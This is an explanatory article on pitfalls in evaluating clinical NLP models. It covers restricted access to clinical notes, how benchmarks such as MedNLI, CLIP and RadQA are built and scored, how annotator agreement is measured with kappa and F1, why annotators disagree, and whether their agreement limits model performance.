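# Pitfalls of evaluating clinical NLP models: annotator disagreement, dataset shift and test data seen in pretraining

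## What does a clinical NLP benchmark score measure?

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) uses computer models to extract information from clinical text, such as the discharge summaries, progress notes and radiology reports that doctors and nurses write while caring for patients. A hospital might use such a model to find patients whose scans need a follow-up, answer a doctor's question about a long record, or remove names from notes before researchers see them. Researchers compare these models mostly by benchmarks. A benchmark has a fixed set of inputs, a reference label giving the correct answer for each input, and a rule for scoring a model's output against these labels, which are often called the gold standard.

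Clinicians write notes quickly, for colleagues who already know the context. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), a comparison of twelve language models on hospital notes, gives examples: a doubled phrase ("no evidence of evidence of fracture"), specialist terms throughout, and unexplained abbreviations. Journal articles cover the same diseases in edited prose. Exam questions differ from notes even more, because an examiner has already picked out the relevant facts and made sure that one option is best. Notes also differ a good deal from one another. In *Clinical Document Corpora*, Hahn (2024) cites a German standard list with more than 400 types of clinical document, and abbreviations that only the staff of one hospital understand.

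### Why so few notes are public

Privacy law largely decides which notes researchers can test on. Under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital that removes 18 kinds of identifying detail may release notes to outsiders, usually under a data use agreement, a contract on how the recipient will store and use them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has no such list and, on Hahn's reading, requires patients' explicit consent for any use outside the hospital. German hospitals mostly respond by releasing nothing. Hahn counted 32 distinct collections of real German clinical documents, and outside researchers can access almost none of them. *A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Šuster, Tulkens and Daelemans, 2017) lists four collections that, probably for legal reasons, became smaller or unavailable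 after researchers had published results on them.

Much of the English clinical text that is still public comes from Boston. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a family of databases of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital there. MIMIC-III covers intensive care patients and contains 2,078,705 notes, according to Romanov and Shivade (2018) in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*. The newer MIMIC-IV also covers the emergency department and the rest of the hospital. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023) released 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports from it in *MIMIC-IV-Note*.

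Researchers anywhere can apply for access to MIMIC through PhysioNet, the online repository that hosts it. They complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone in it. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) treats sending notes to an online language model as sharing. It recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines and allows a cloud service only where the researcher can verify that the provider keeps none of the data. This makes the strongest commercial models hard to test on MIMIC, because they run only on their makers' servers. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) also warned in June of significant delays in reviewing applications.

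The other long-standing source is a series of shared tasks, competitions in which organisers release labelled notes and score every team's system on the same held-out test set. The research centre i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside), at Partners HealthCare in Boston, started the series, which Harvard Medical School now runs as n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges). n2c2's *Data Sets* lists tasks from 2006 onwards on subjects such as smoking status, obesity, medication and adverse drug events, typically with 300 to 1,300 documents each.

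Privacy restrictions have also reduced these sets. The organisers never released the 1,000 psychiatric intake notes of 2016 beyond the original competition. The 2010 set originally contained notes from Partners, Beth Israel Deaconess and the University of Pittsburgh, but the Pittsburgh notes are no longer available, which leaves only notes from Boston. *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition* reports that 170 of the 349 training notes and 256 of the 477 test notes remain. The 2018 drug-event set consists of 505 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, so the two families of datasets overlap.

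### The tasks

Concept extraction means marking the medically important phrases in a note and labeling each one by type. The 2010 i2b2 task had three types: problems, tests and treatments. In "started heparin after CT confirmed pulmonary embolism", a system should mark heparin as a treatment, CT as a test and pulmonary embolism as a problem.

Note classification puts a whole document, or a part of one, into a category. In the 2006 i2b2 task, systems sorted discharge summaries by the patient's smoking status into five classes, which *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records* lists as past smoker, current smoker, smoker, non-smoker and unknown. *CLIP* classifies individual sentences. For that dataset, Mullenbach, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2021) had doctors read 718 MIMIC-III discharge notes from 2001 to 2012 and label each sentence that calls for some action after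 the patient leaves. The seven types of label include appointments, laboratory tests, imaging and instructions to the patient.

De-identification removes names, dates and other identifying details, so "Mr Hall returned on 3 May" becomes "Mr ___ returned on ___". Johnson and colleagues used three underscores in this way in MIMIC-IV-Note.

MedNLI, Romanov and Shivade's benchmark, tests inference between sentences. The model receives a premise from a MIMIC-III note and a hypothesis, and has to classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Aorta is mildly tortuous and calcified" contradicts "the aorta is normal". A premise reporting mild heart failure on a chest X-ray neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis that the patient has a cough.

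*RadQA* (Soni, Gudala and colleagues, 2022) is a question-answering dataset with 3,074 questions about 1,009 radiology reports from MIMIC-III. Answers are quoted from the report. For example, the answer to "Did the cardiac silhouette enlarge?" is "enlarged in size". The doctors who wrote the questions saw only the reason for ordering the scan, so some questions have no answer in the report, as happens in practice.

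Medical exam questions raise no privacy concerns, which is partly why they are so prominent in published results. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a set of questions from real and mock licensing exams freely available online. Its English part has 12,723 questions. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days after unprotected sex on holiday. His urine contains white blood cells but grows nothing in culture, and the correct option of four is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) collected 193,155 questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and from mock tests on open websites and in books. Its questions are much shorter than MedQA's.

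PubMedQA usually appears beside these two, although it uses journal abstracts. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. They removed the conclusion from each abstract, and the model must answer yes, no or maybe from the rest. Experts labelled 1,000 of these items, 500 of which form the test set.

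Scores on the exam sets have risen considerably. The best system in 2020 answered 36.7% of MedQA's English questions correctly, and the best in 2022 answered 47% of MedMCQA's. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 current models and found mean scores of 78.4% on MedQA and 65.6% on MedMCQA, though small models pull these averages down. They describe MultiMedQA, an older suite that includes all three sets, as mostly saturated, meaning the best models now score too high for it to separate them.

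### How a benchmark is made

Benchmark builders first choose the text, which limits what the score can measure. Romanov and Shivade used only sentences from the "Past Medical History" section of notes. Mullenbach and colleagues sampled only patients who survived intensive care. Soni and colleagues excluded patients with more than 36 radiology reports, then drew 100 of the remaining patients at random and used all their reports.

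The annotators, who assign the labels, next receive written guidelines. CLIP's guidelines exclude "See your endocrinologist as needed" from the appointment label because the sentence adds nothing to the patient's usual care. RadQA's guidelines tell annotators to mark the shortest stretch of text that answers the question. These rules are sensible, but they are conventions, and a model can interpret a note correctly and still lose points for not following them.

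Ideally, two experts label every item independently. The benchmark's builders report inter-annotator agreement, often as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. When the two experts disagree, they settle on a single label through discussion or a third expert decides, a step called adjudication. Soni and colleagues followed this procedure for all of RadQA's answers. For PubMedQA, one annotator saw the paper's conclusion and the other did not. They discussed their differences and dropped any item on which they still disagreed. Removing items that divided experts makes the labels cleaner, but presumably also makes the test easier.

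Doctors' time is expensive, so many clinical datasets have few or no labels checked by a second annotator. Four physicians and a resident took three months to label CLIP, and its published agreement figure is based on 13 of its 718 notes. In a pilot study for MedNLI, two radiologists judged each other's sentence pairs, but the final 14,049 pairs have one label each because the project lacked the time and money for more.

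Finally, the builders split the items into a training set, a development set for adjusting the model, and a test set for the score. Near-copies on both sides of the split would let a model score well by remembering training items, so it matters whether the split is by question, document or patient. MedQA's builders removed duplicates and split at random by question. Pal and colleagues kept real exams for testing and mock tests for training, and dropped test questions that closely matched others. MedNLI keeps each premise in a single set, and CLIP does the same with each document. Of the three MIMIC benchmarks, only RadQA has a splitting rule that guarantees each patient appears in just one set. The drawback is that its test set comes from only ten people, because 100 patients are divided 8:1:1.

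### How the scoring works

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. It works well enough for exam questions, where each option is correct about equally often, but poorly for rare findings. In CLIP's training notes, 6.55% of sentences have the patient-instruction label and 0.18% have the imaging label. The following counts are for a hypothetical model on 10,000 sentences with those proportions.

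| Label | Sentences with the label | Sentences flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient instructions | 655 | 660 | 560 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Imaging | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Both, counts pooled | 673 | 672 | 566 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are right, 6 of 12 for imaging. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, 6 of 18. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. On imaging the model makes 18 errors (6 false flags and 12 misses), so its accuracy is 99.82%. A model that never flagged imaging would have the same accuracy, because it would miss all 18 true cases, but its F1 would be zero.

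There are two common ways to combine the results for several labels into one figure. Micro F1 is calculated from the pooled counts, as in the last row of the table, so common labels dominate it. Macro F1 is the plain average of the separate F1 scores, here (0.85 + 0.40) ÷ 2, or about 0.63. The same output therefore scores 0.84 or 0.63, depending on the method. A similar gap appears in *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*, where the best of the T5 models (a family of general language models from Google) reached a micro F1 of 0.80 and a macro F1 of 0.66 on CLIP. If a paper reports only micro F1, readers may miss poor performance on the rare labels, which can be the ones that matter most to a patient.

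Some models output a probability, and the user has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks cases, without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. If two positive cases get 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model orders five of the six possible pairs correctly and its AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUC ignores how rare positive cases are, so when they are rare, a model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms.

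Each of these scores needs a baseline for comparison. On PubMedQA, answering "yes" every time gives an accuracy of 55.2%, but a macro F1 of only 0.24. Scores also depend on the rule for matching answers. If a model answers RadQA's heart question with "heart is enlarged in size", it scores 0 on exact match and 0.75 on word-level F1. Warner and colleagues found in preliminary runs that the grader marked some correct multiple-choice answers wrong because of their format, so they had to write a more tolerant grader.

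### What the model brings to the test

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of text. Developers can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, or leave it unchanged and prompt it, which means putting instructions and perhaps a few worked examples into the input. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* covers both methods, and its clinical T5 models were pretrained on MIMIC notes before fine-tuning on MedNLI, RadQA and CLIP. Warner and colleagues used prompting, now the usual way to test large general models. Developers of such models seldom publish a full list of the pretraining text.

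The 0.80 on CLIP measures how closely one model's output matched the marks that a few doctors made on 100 discharge notes from one hospital. It measures the ability to find follow-up items in hospital notes only if three assumptions hold. First, the labels have to be right, but the published check on them covers only 13 notes. Second, the test notes, which describe intensive care patients in Boston before 2013, have to resemble the notes the model will be used on, such as those from a rural clinic in 2026. Third, the test must not have been in the model's training data, which is hard to confirm when exam questions are on open websites and developers pretrain clinical models on the same MIMIC notes that the benchmarks are drawn from.

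## How much do clinical annotators disagree, and how is it measured?

No laboratory test can verify most clinical labels. The only check on one expert's reading of a note is another expert's reading, so benchmark builders report inter-annotator agreement. High agreement suggests that the annotators understood the guidelines in the same way, but it does not prove the labels correct, because two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong (Artstein and Poesio, 2008, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*). If experts often disagree, either some of them are making mistakes or the question doesn't have a single answer.

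### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose annotators A and B read 100 notes and record whether each one mentions a fall. Both say yes to 20 notes and no to 65. Only A says yes to another 10, and only B says yes to the remaining 5. Observed agreement, the share of notes with matching labels, is (20 + 65) ÷ 100 = 0.85.

Some of those matches would occur even if neither of them read the notes. Two people who answer yes or no by tossing a coin agree half the time, and with three equally likely labels they would agree a third of the time. Cohen's kappa estimates this chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label. A says yes to 30% of notes and B to 25%. If they did so regardless of content, both would say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of notes and both would say no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, so expected agreement is 0.60. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the annotators filled:

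kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Researchers often describe kappa values in words, but they use different scales. A kappa of 0.625 is "substantial" on the most common scale but "moderate" on the stricter one that Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) use in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. It is also below 0.67, which computational linguists often treat as the lowest tolerable value.

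Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several annotators by counting pairs. Five annotators form ten pairs. If four of them label a note yes and one labels it no, six pairs agree, so the note scores 0.6. A three-to-two split scores 0.4. The observed agreement is the average score over all notes. Fleiss calculated the expected agreement from everyone's pooled labels. If 30% of all labels are yes, the expected agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The rest of the formula is the same. Pooling usually makes little difference, and would give 0.624 for A and B.

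Pairwise F1 scores one annotator against another the way researchers score a model, with A's labels as the reference and B's as the model's output. B said yes 25 times and A agreed with 20 of these, so precision is 0.80. B found 20 of A's 30, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.727. *RLIMS-P*, which measures agreement between two curators of journal abstracts, notes that exchanging the annotators only swaps precision and recall, so F1 is the same whichever one is the reference. F1 can also be calculated from the 20 joint yeses and the 15 splits, as (2 × 20) ÷ (2 × 20 + 15), or 40 ÷ 55, which leaves out the 65 joint noes.

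### When nobody can count the negatives

Leaving out the cases where both annotators said no is useful in concept extraction, where annotators mark phrases in running text. Calculating kappa requires a count of the phrases that both annotators considered and left unmarked, and no such count exists. A 150-word note contains 11,325 sequences of one or more consecutive words, and annotators would never consider marking most of them.

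Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) argued that the exact number of joint noes hardly matters once it is large. If the 20 joint yeses and the disagreements of 10 and 5 stay the same but the joint noes increase from 65 to 9,965, observed agreement rises to 0.9985, expected agreement to 0.9945, and kappa to 0.727, which is the F1 value. *F-measure* (2025), an online tutorial, shows the same convergence in code.

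Let a be the number of items both annotators mark yes, b and c the numbers that only the first or only the second marks yes, and d the number both mark no. Then kappa = 2(ad − bc) ÷ [d(2a + b + c) + b(a + b) + c(a + c)]. As d grows, the terms without d become negligible and d cancels out, so kappa approaches 2a ÷ (2a + b + c), which is F1. When negatives are practically unlimited, researchers can therefore report F1 without inventing a figure for d.

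### Why a rare label can give a low kappa

In that example, kappa rose because the extra notes were all easy negatives. Kappa falls if the label becomes rarer while the number of disagreements stays the same. The last row below has the same 85% agreement as the first, but only two notes that both annotators marked yes.

| Both yes | Both no | A alone yes | B alone yes | Observed agreement | Kappa | F1 |
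|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65 | 10 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.727 |
| 20 | 9,965 | 10 | 5 | 0.9985 | 0.727 | 0.727 |
| 2 | 83 | 10 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.134 | 0.211 |

In the last row, both annotators say no to about nine notes in ten, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.83. The 15 disputes account for nearly all of the remaining 0.17. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. It also appears in *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, where ear, nose and throat consultants judged whether a model's answer would have influenced their own decision. Their ratings were the same in 91.7% of cases, yet Fleiss' kappa was −0.028, slightly worse than chance, because nearly all the ratings were in the same category.

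A low kappa of this sort also reflects real disagreement. In the last row, at least one annotator said yes to 17 notes, and they disagreed about 15 of them. That is a problem for anyone trying to find falls, however well the two agree on notes without one. The documentation of GATE, a text-processing toolkit, recommends reporting agreement on positives and on negatives separately, alongside kappa. Positive agreement is the same as F1, and negative agreement is the same formula applied to the noes. They are 0.73 and 0.90 for the first row, and 0.21 and 0.92 for the last, which shows that the problem in the last row is low agreement on positives.

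### How much of a phrase has to match

Two annotators can agree that a note gives the duration of a treatment and still mark different words. In the 2018 n2c2 medication notes, some published labels cover "for 3 weeks" and others only "3 weeks". Under strict matching, two annotations match only if they have the same type and start and end at the same place. Lenient matching requires only the same type and some overlap.

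The choice between strict and lenient matching can change a score considerably. *Med7* (Kormilitzin, Vaci and colleagues, 2020) reports that a medication extraction model had an F1 of 0.893 with strict matching and 0.957 with lenient matching on the 202 test notes of that task. For dose frequency, F1 rose from 0.792 to 0.979, so most of the apparent errors there were about where a phrase began or ended.

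Oliveira, Peters and colleagues (2020), in *SemClinBr*, measured the effect on human annotators. Two people labelled each of 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes from several hospitals and specialties, using about 100 concept types. When calculating agreement, the researchers gave half credit for overlapping phrases. They also repeated the calculation with the types merged into broad groups, so that "Finding" and "Sign or Symptom" both counted as disorders.

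| | Same specific type | Same broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Identical phrase | 0.708 | 0.774 |
| Overlapping phrase | 0.834 | 0.921 |

The same annotations therefore give 71% or 92% agreement, depending on the matching rule. The formula also affects the result. Oliveira and colleagues divided matches by matches plus non-matches. Like F1, this leaves out joint negatives, but it counts each match once, while F1 counts it twice. If every unmatched yes counts as one non-match, their formula gives A and B 20 ÷ 35 = 0.57, compared with an F1 of 0.73. Agreement figures from two corpora are comparable only if they use the same matching rule and the same formula.

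Some papers report agreement between each annotator and the adjudicated label, which is nearly always higher than agreement between annotators because the adjudicator builds the final label from the annotators' own. In SemClinBr, adjudicators could neither delete an annotation that both annotators had made nor add a new one, so they mostly chose between two existing answers. If an adjudicator settles the 15 disputes between A and B by siding with A on 8 and B on 7, A matches the final labels on 93 notes and B on 92, although they match each other on only 85. Oliveira and colleagues cite a clinical corpus with an agreement of 0.73 between annotators and 0.83 between annotators and adjudicator. The lower figure better indicates how closely a new pair of experts would reproduce the labels.

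### What the studies found

MedNLI, the benchmark of inferences from patients' histories, has one of the higher levels of agreement. In the pilot study, each of two radiologists wrote three hypotheses per premise (one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false), and the other labelled them without seeing the intended labels. Romanov and Shivade found a kappa of 0.78 over 552 pairs. Since the writers produced the three labels in equal numbers, chance agreement is one third, so a kappa of 0.78 means that the radiologists agreed on about 85% of pairs and disagreed on about 80 of the 552. A and B had the same raw agreement but a kappa of 0.625, because they used two labels unevenly, which produces more matches by chance.

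Most of the radiologists' disagreements were between "definitely true" and "maybe true". One radiologist would consider what is generally true, while the other would consider exceptions, such as a patient who is lying or pregnant. Unweighted kappa penalises these disagreements as much as those between "definitely true" and "definitely false". Artstein and Poesio describe weighted versions that penalise smaller disagreements less, though someone has to choose the weights.

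Agreement in SemClinBr depended heavily on the type of concept. With strict matching, it was about 0.88 for drugs, which are mostly single words, and about 0.67 for diseases, which usually take several. Agreement also varied between notes, and 387 of the 1,000 did not exceed the 0.67 threshold. Oliveira and colleagues compared SemClinBr with five other corpora, whose strict agreement ranged from 0.69 to 0.84, so its agreement is at the low end but not unusual. SemClinBr also had more varied notes and much more fine-grained concept types than most of the others.

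Annotators can agree closely because they trained together. Kormilitzin and colleagues drew ten of the 202 n2c2 test notes at random and had two trained annotators label them again under the official guidelines. The two reached an F1 of 0.989 with each other but only 0.924 with the published labels. The gap was widest for dosage, where they scored 0.986 with each other and 0.801 with the published labels. They evidently shared a reading of the guidelines that differed from the original annotators' reading. Ten notes are too few for precise figures by category, and the comparison does not show which reading was right. Some of the published labels may be errors.

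Annotators also agree more when the task is narrow. A senior neurologist, a third-year medical student and a pre-medical student marked neurological signs and symptoms in 15 notes, ignoring diagnoses and modifiers such as "right" or "severe". They agreed on 88.9% of text spans on average, despite their differences in experience. They discussed their disagreements after each batch of five notes, but agreement did not improve significantly from one batch to the next.

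Agreement is much lower when annotators have to judge what a note implies. For *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (2026), Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues asked five clinicians to read 300 intensive care notes from MIMIC-III. The clinicians judged whether each note's writer believed the patient was improving, deteriorating or neither, or gave no indication. Fleiss' kappa was 0.186. All five clinicians agreed on only 32 notes, and at least four agreed on 110. Pairs of clinicians agreed most on notes written shortly before a patient's death, when the outlook was presumably clearest.

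Nagoor and colleagues recruited fifteen clinicians over two years, but ten dropped out because of the work involved and the training required for access to MIMIC. The 300 notes were meant to be a pilot but became the whole dataset.

Agreement can also be low when annotators have no notes to interpret. In a study by Sylolypavan and colleagues, 11 intensive care consultants from one Glasgow hospital rated how ill patients were on a five-point scale. Each of the 60 cases consisted of six numbers, such as heart rate, blood pressure and the amount of adrenaline given. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.383. One consultant put 3.3% of the cases in the middle category, and another put 36.7% there.

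Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on records from a Swiss hospital. The models also disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.255 between pairs. Sixty cases are very few to train a model on, so some of that disagreement probably reflects unstable models rather than differences between consultants.

### Why annotators disagree, and what would help

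An agreement figure doesn't show why annotators disagreed, and different causes need different remedies. The simplest cause is a slip, such as overlooking a drug name or forgetting that a rarely used label exists. Adding annotators helps to catch slips. If two people each miss 10% of the drug names, and their slips are independent, both will miss only 1%, and an adjudicator can restore the names that only one of them missed. *Abbreviation definition identification based on automatic precision estimates* provides some evidence for this from journal abstracts. Four people labelled the same 250 records, then reconciled their labels in pairs, and both reconciled versions were closer to the final consensus than any one person's labels. Part of that gain is expected because the same four people made the consensus.

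Annotators' mistakes are not always independent. The annotation software for SemClinBr saved time by suggesting labels based on earlier annotations, but annotators came to trust it and accepted suggestions without checking them. This spread old mistakes through the corpus, sometimes overriding newer guidelines. When two annotators accept the same wrong suggestion, their labels match, so the mistake counts as agreement.

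Disagreement caused by vague guidelines needs a different remedy. Most of the disputes that Oliveira and colleagues examined were about where a phrase begins and ends, such as whether to mark "the treatment" or just "treatment", rather than what it means. A third annotator would only produce a majority for one convention or the other. A written rule fixes the problem with less work, and the team revised its guidelines until agreement had stayed stable for three rounds.

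Even so, some conventions are hard to write down. In SemClinBr, "right central venous access" has to be split into a side and a device, while "chronic kidney disease stage 5" stays whole. Annotators kept getting such cases wrong despite worked examples. The medical vocabulary behind the labels is also inconsistent, classing "chronic back pain" as a symptom and "chronic low back pain" as a disease.

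Sometimes the note lacks the information annotators need to choose a label. In Portuguese notes, "EM" can stand for myocardial infarction, multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, and without enough context annotators have to guess. In *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, physicians and a non-medical rater judged whether sentences containing a word such as "no" actually negated a finding. They agreed on 87.4% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.745, and one rater had originally marked 72% of the disputed sentences as ambiguous. The study then merged "ambiguous" with "affirmed", so the final two labels don't record that doubt. Adding annotators would not supply the missing information, though the rest of the patient's record might. If it doesn't, an "unclear" label is more accurate than a forced choice. Telling annotators to mark doubtful cases as "affirmed" would raise agreement without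 giving them any more information.

The effect of training is harder to isolate because annotators with different backgrounds usually differ in other ways too. In the Swedish study, the non-medical rater called 99 sentences ambiguous and the physicians 71, which may reflect less medical knowledge or just more caution. Medical knowledge doesn't guarantee agreement. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which clinicians identifying pneumonia from chest X-ray reports reached a kappa of only 0.085. Practicing together on sample notes, with feedback, can help annotators agree. Adding annotators helps if they have the expertise the task needs, but otherwise they may outvote the person who has it.

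Finally, annotators may disagree because medicine has no settled answer. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a field trial in which specialist psychiatrists diagnosing major depression reached a kappa of 0.28, and they note continuing disputes over how to define sepsis. The Glasgow severity ratings are probably another example, since the consultants were experienced and all saw the same six numbers. Many judgments of free-text answers probably are too. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, four clinical raters agreed less about the safety of answers than about any other quality. Researchers can add annotators to measure how opinion is divided, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement. Guidelines can impose an answer, which is useful if a hospital needs a consistent rule, but the label then records the rule and not a medical fact.

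A majority vote does not reliably solve this. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained one model on the majority ratings of all 11 consultants and another on the majority ratings of only those consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce most consistently. They then tested both models on distinguishing Swiss patients about to leave intensive care alive from those about to die. The first model scored an F1 of 0.254 and the second 0.438. This result is suggestive at best, because the consultants had rated severity rather than predicted outcomes, but it gives some reason to doubt that adding more votes always improves labels.

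Another option is to keep only the cases on which experts agree. Nagoor and colleagues tested their main models only on the MIMIC notes that at least four of five clinicians had labelled the same way. This excluded 190 of the 300 notes, although a model used on a ward would have to read notes like those too. On physicians' notes, the language models averaged 76% accuracy where at least four clinicians agreed and 82% where all five did, though the 82% is based on only 17 notes.

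## Is agreement between annotators a ceiling on model performance?

Researchers often treat the agreement rate between annotators as a limit on model performance, on the grounds that a model cannot agree with an annotator more than two annotators agree with each other. If two doctors give the same label to 82% of notes, a model that scores 82% has supposedly done as well as any model can. The reasoning is that where experts disagree, a model has nothing consistent to learn.

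Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), looked for the origin of this idea. They and a professional search service separately searched for papers that state it and for the sources those papers cite. They quote six papers, some by very prominent researchers, and none cites a source. The quoted claims differ. Resnik and Lin write of a limit on "our ability to measure automated performance", which is fairly easy to defend. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim make a much stronger claim, calling average agreement an upper bound "on the accuracy of any classifier".

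The strong version is still popular. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, list more than a dozen later papers that repeat it, along with university lectures and the slides for a well-known NLP textbook.

### The arithmetic

A model can agree with each annotator more often than the annotators agree with each other. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of yes/no items, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question match, so the annotators agree on 82%. A perfect model agrees with each annotator on the 90% of items that annotator gets right. A model that is right on 95% of items, with errors independent of the annotators', agrees with each on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%.

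More generally, if each annotator is right with probability r and the model with probability m, the model's agreement with an annotator exceeds the annotators' agreement with each other by (m − r)(2r − 1). If annotators are right more than half the time, a model that is more accurate than they are will therefore agree with them more often than they agree with each other. When errors are independent, calling agreement between annotators a ceiling means assuming that no model can be more accurate than a single annotator.

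*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, does this calculation in reverse, estimating annotators' accuracy from their agreement. Its annotators chose among three labels, and pairs of them agreed on 71.7% of items. If their errors are independent and fall equally on the two wrong labels, each annotator is right about 83.9% of the time. The same assumptions predict that all three annotators will agree on about 59% of items, which matches the observed rate. The match is reassuring, but a calculation based only on agreement can't detect mistakes that every annotator makes.

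The result is different if the two annotators make the same mistakes on 10% of items. They then agree on every item, while a perfect model agrees with each of them on only 90%. The table shows cases between these extremes, with each annotator still right on 90% of items.

| Items on which both annotators are wrong | Agreement between annotators | Perfect model's agreement with each |
|---|---|---|
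| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 90% |
| 5% (half of each annotator's errors) | 90% | 90% |
| 10% (all errors) | 100% | 90% |

A perfect model therefore scores higher than the annotators' agreement only if the annotators share less than half of their errors. Clinical annotators can easily share errors. For example, those working on the Brazilian corpus SemClinBr accepted the same wrong suggestions from their software. A model that learned such errors could score 100% against the labels, ten points more than a perfect model.

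### Systems that beat the annotators

Boguslav and Cohen also searched for published systems that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. From about 100 candidate papers, they found 20 such systems in six papers, four of them biomedical. The clinical tasks included recognizing entities in notes and detecting heart attacks from patient records. The median score of the 20 systems was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75.

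These cases show that a system can score above the reported agreement, but not how often this happens, because Boguslav and Cohen were looking for such cases. Some of the results also depend on which measure of agreement the systems are compared with. In a competition to extract timelines from notes at the Mayo Clinic, many systems matched or beat the agreement between two annotators, but only a few beat the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator, which is the harder test.

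*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared recent language models with physicians at scoring free-text answers to clinical cases. On three of five tasks, the best commercial model agreed with physicians more than physicians agreed with each other (82% against 77%, 91% against 88%, and 68% against 67%). It agreed less on the other two (87% against 92% and 84% against 95%), and no single model matched the physicians on all five. Choosing the best of three models for each task favours the models a little, and the one-point lead is not meaningful.

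In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models came closer to expert panels' scores than a second human panel did, but the second panel scored only 30 cases, while the jury scored 300.

### When the claim holds

Richie and colleagues used simulations to find out when a model beats agreement. In the first, each item is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each annotator says yes with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), the logistic function. An item with x = 0 gets a yes half the time, and one with x = 1 gets a yes 73% of the time. The simulation then runs as follows:

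1. Both annotators independently label the same 100 test items.
2. The first annotator labels 500 training items and the second labels a different 500.
3. A logistic regression, which fits a curve of the same shape, learns from all 1,000 training labels.
4. The researchers compare the model's test predictions with each annotator's labels, average the two results, and compare this average with the annotators' agreement with each other.

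Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 was 0.67 and the annotators' was 0.58. Cohen's kappa was about 0.35 for the model and 0.16 for the annotators.

The model agrees with each annotator more often than they agree with each other because it always gives the more likely answer. For an item with x = 1, two annotators agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27² = 0.61. The model always answers yes, so it agrees with each of them 73% of the time. The two annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling the items twice. A person's agreement with their own earlier labels therefore isn't a ceiling either. The model has learned which label an annotator would usually give, not a truth that the annotators missed, because the simulation contains no true labels beyond these probabilities.

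The second set of simulations varied four conditions, with 400 runs for each of 54 combinations.

Richie and colleagues first tested annotator bias by making one annotator more likely to say yes and the other more likely to say no. The model's lead over inter-annotator agreement grew despite the contradictory training labels, because the model learned a threshold between theirs. This put it closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

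They next made the annotators less noisy. At the lowest noise level, an annotator who would previously have said yes to an item 73% of the time did so more than 99% of the time. In some of these settings, kappa between annotators rose to between 0.6 and 0.7, which is more typical of published datasets. The model could still score higher than the annotators because some items remained borderline.

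The third change gave the annotators a second variable that the model was not given, as would happen if clinical annotators read a patient's whole record while the model received only one note. This reduced the model's lead and sometimes reversed it. The fourth change made the model noisy too, so that it no longer always gave the more likely answer.

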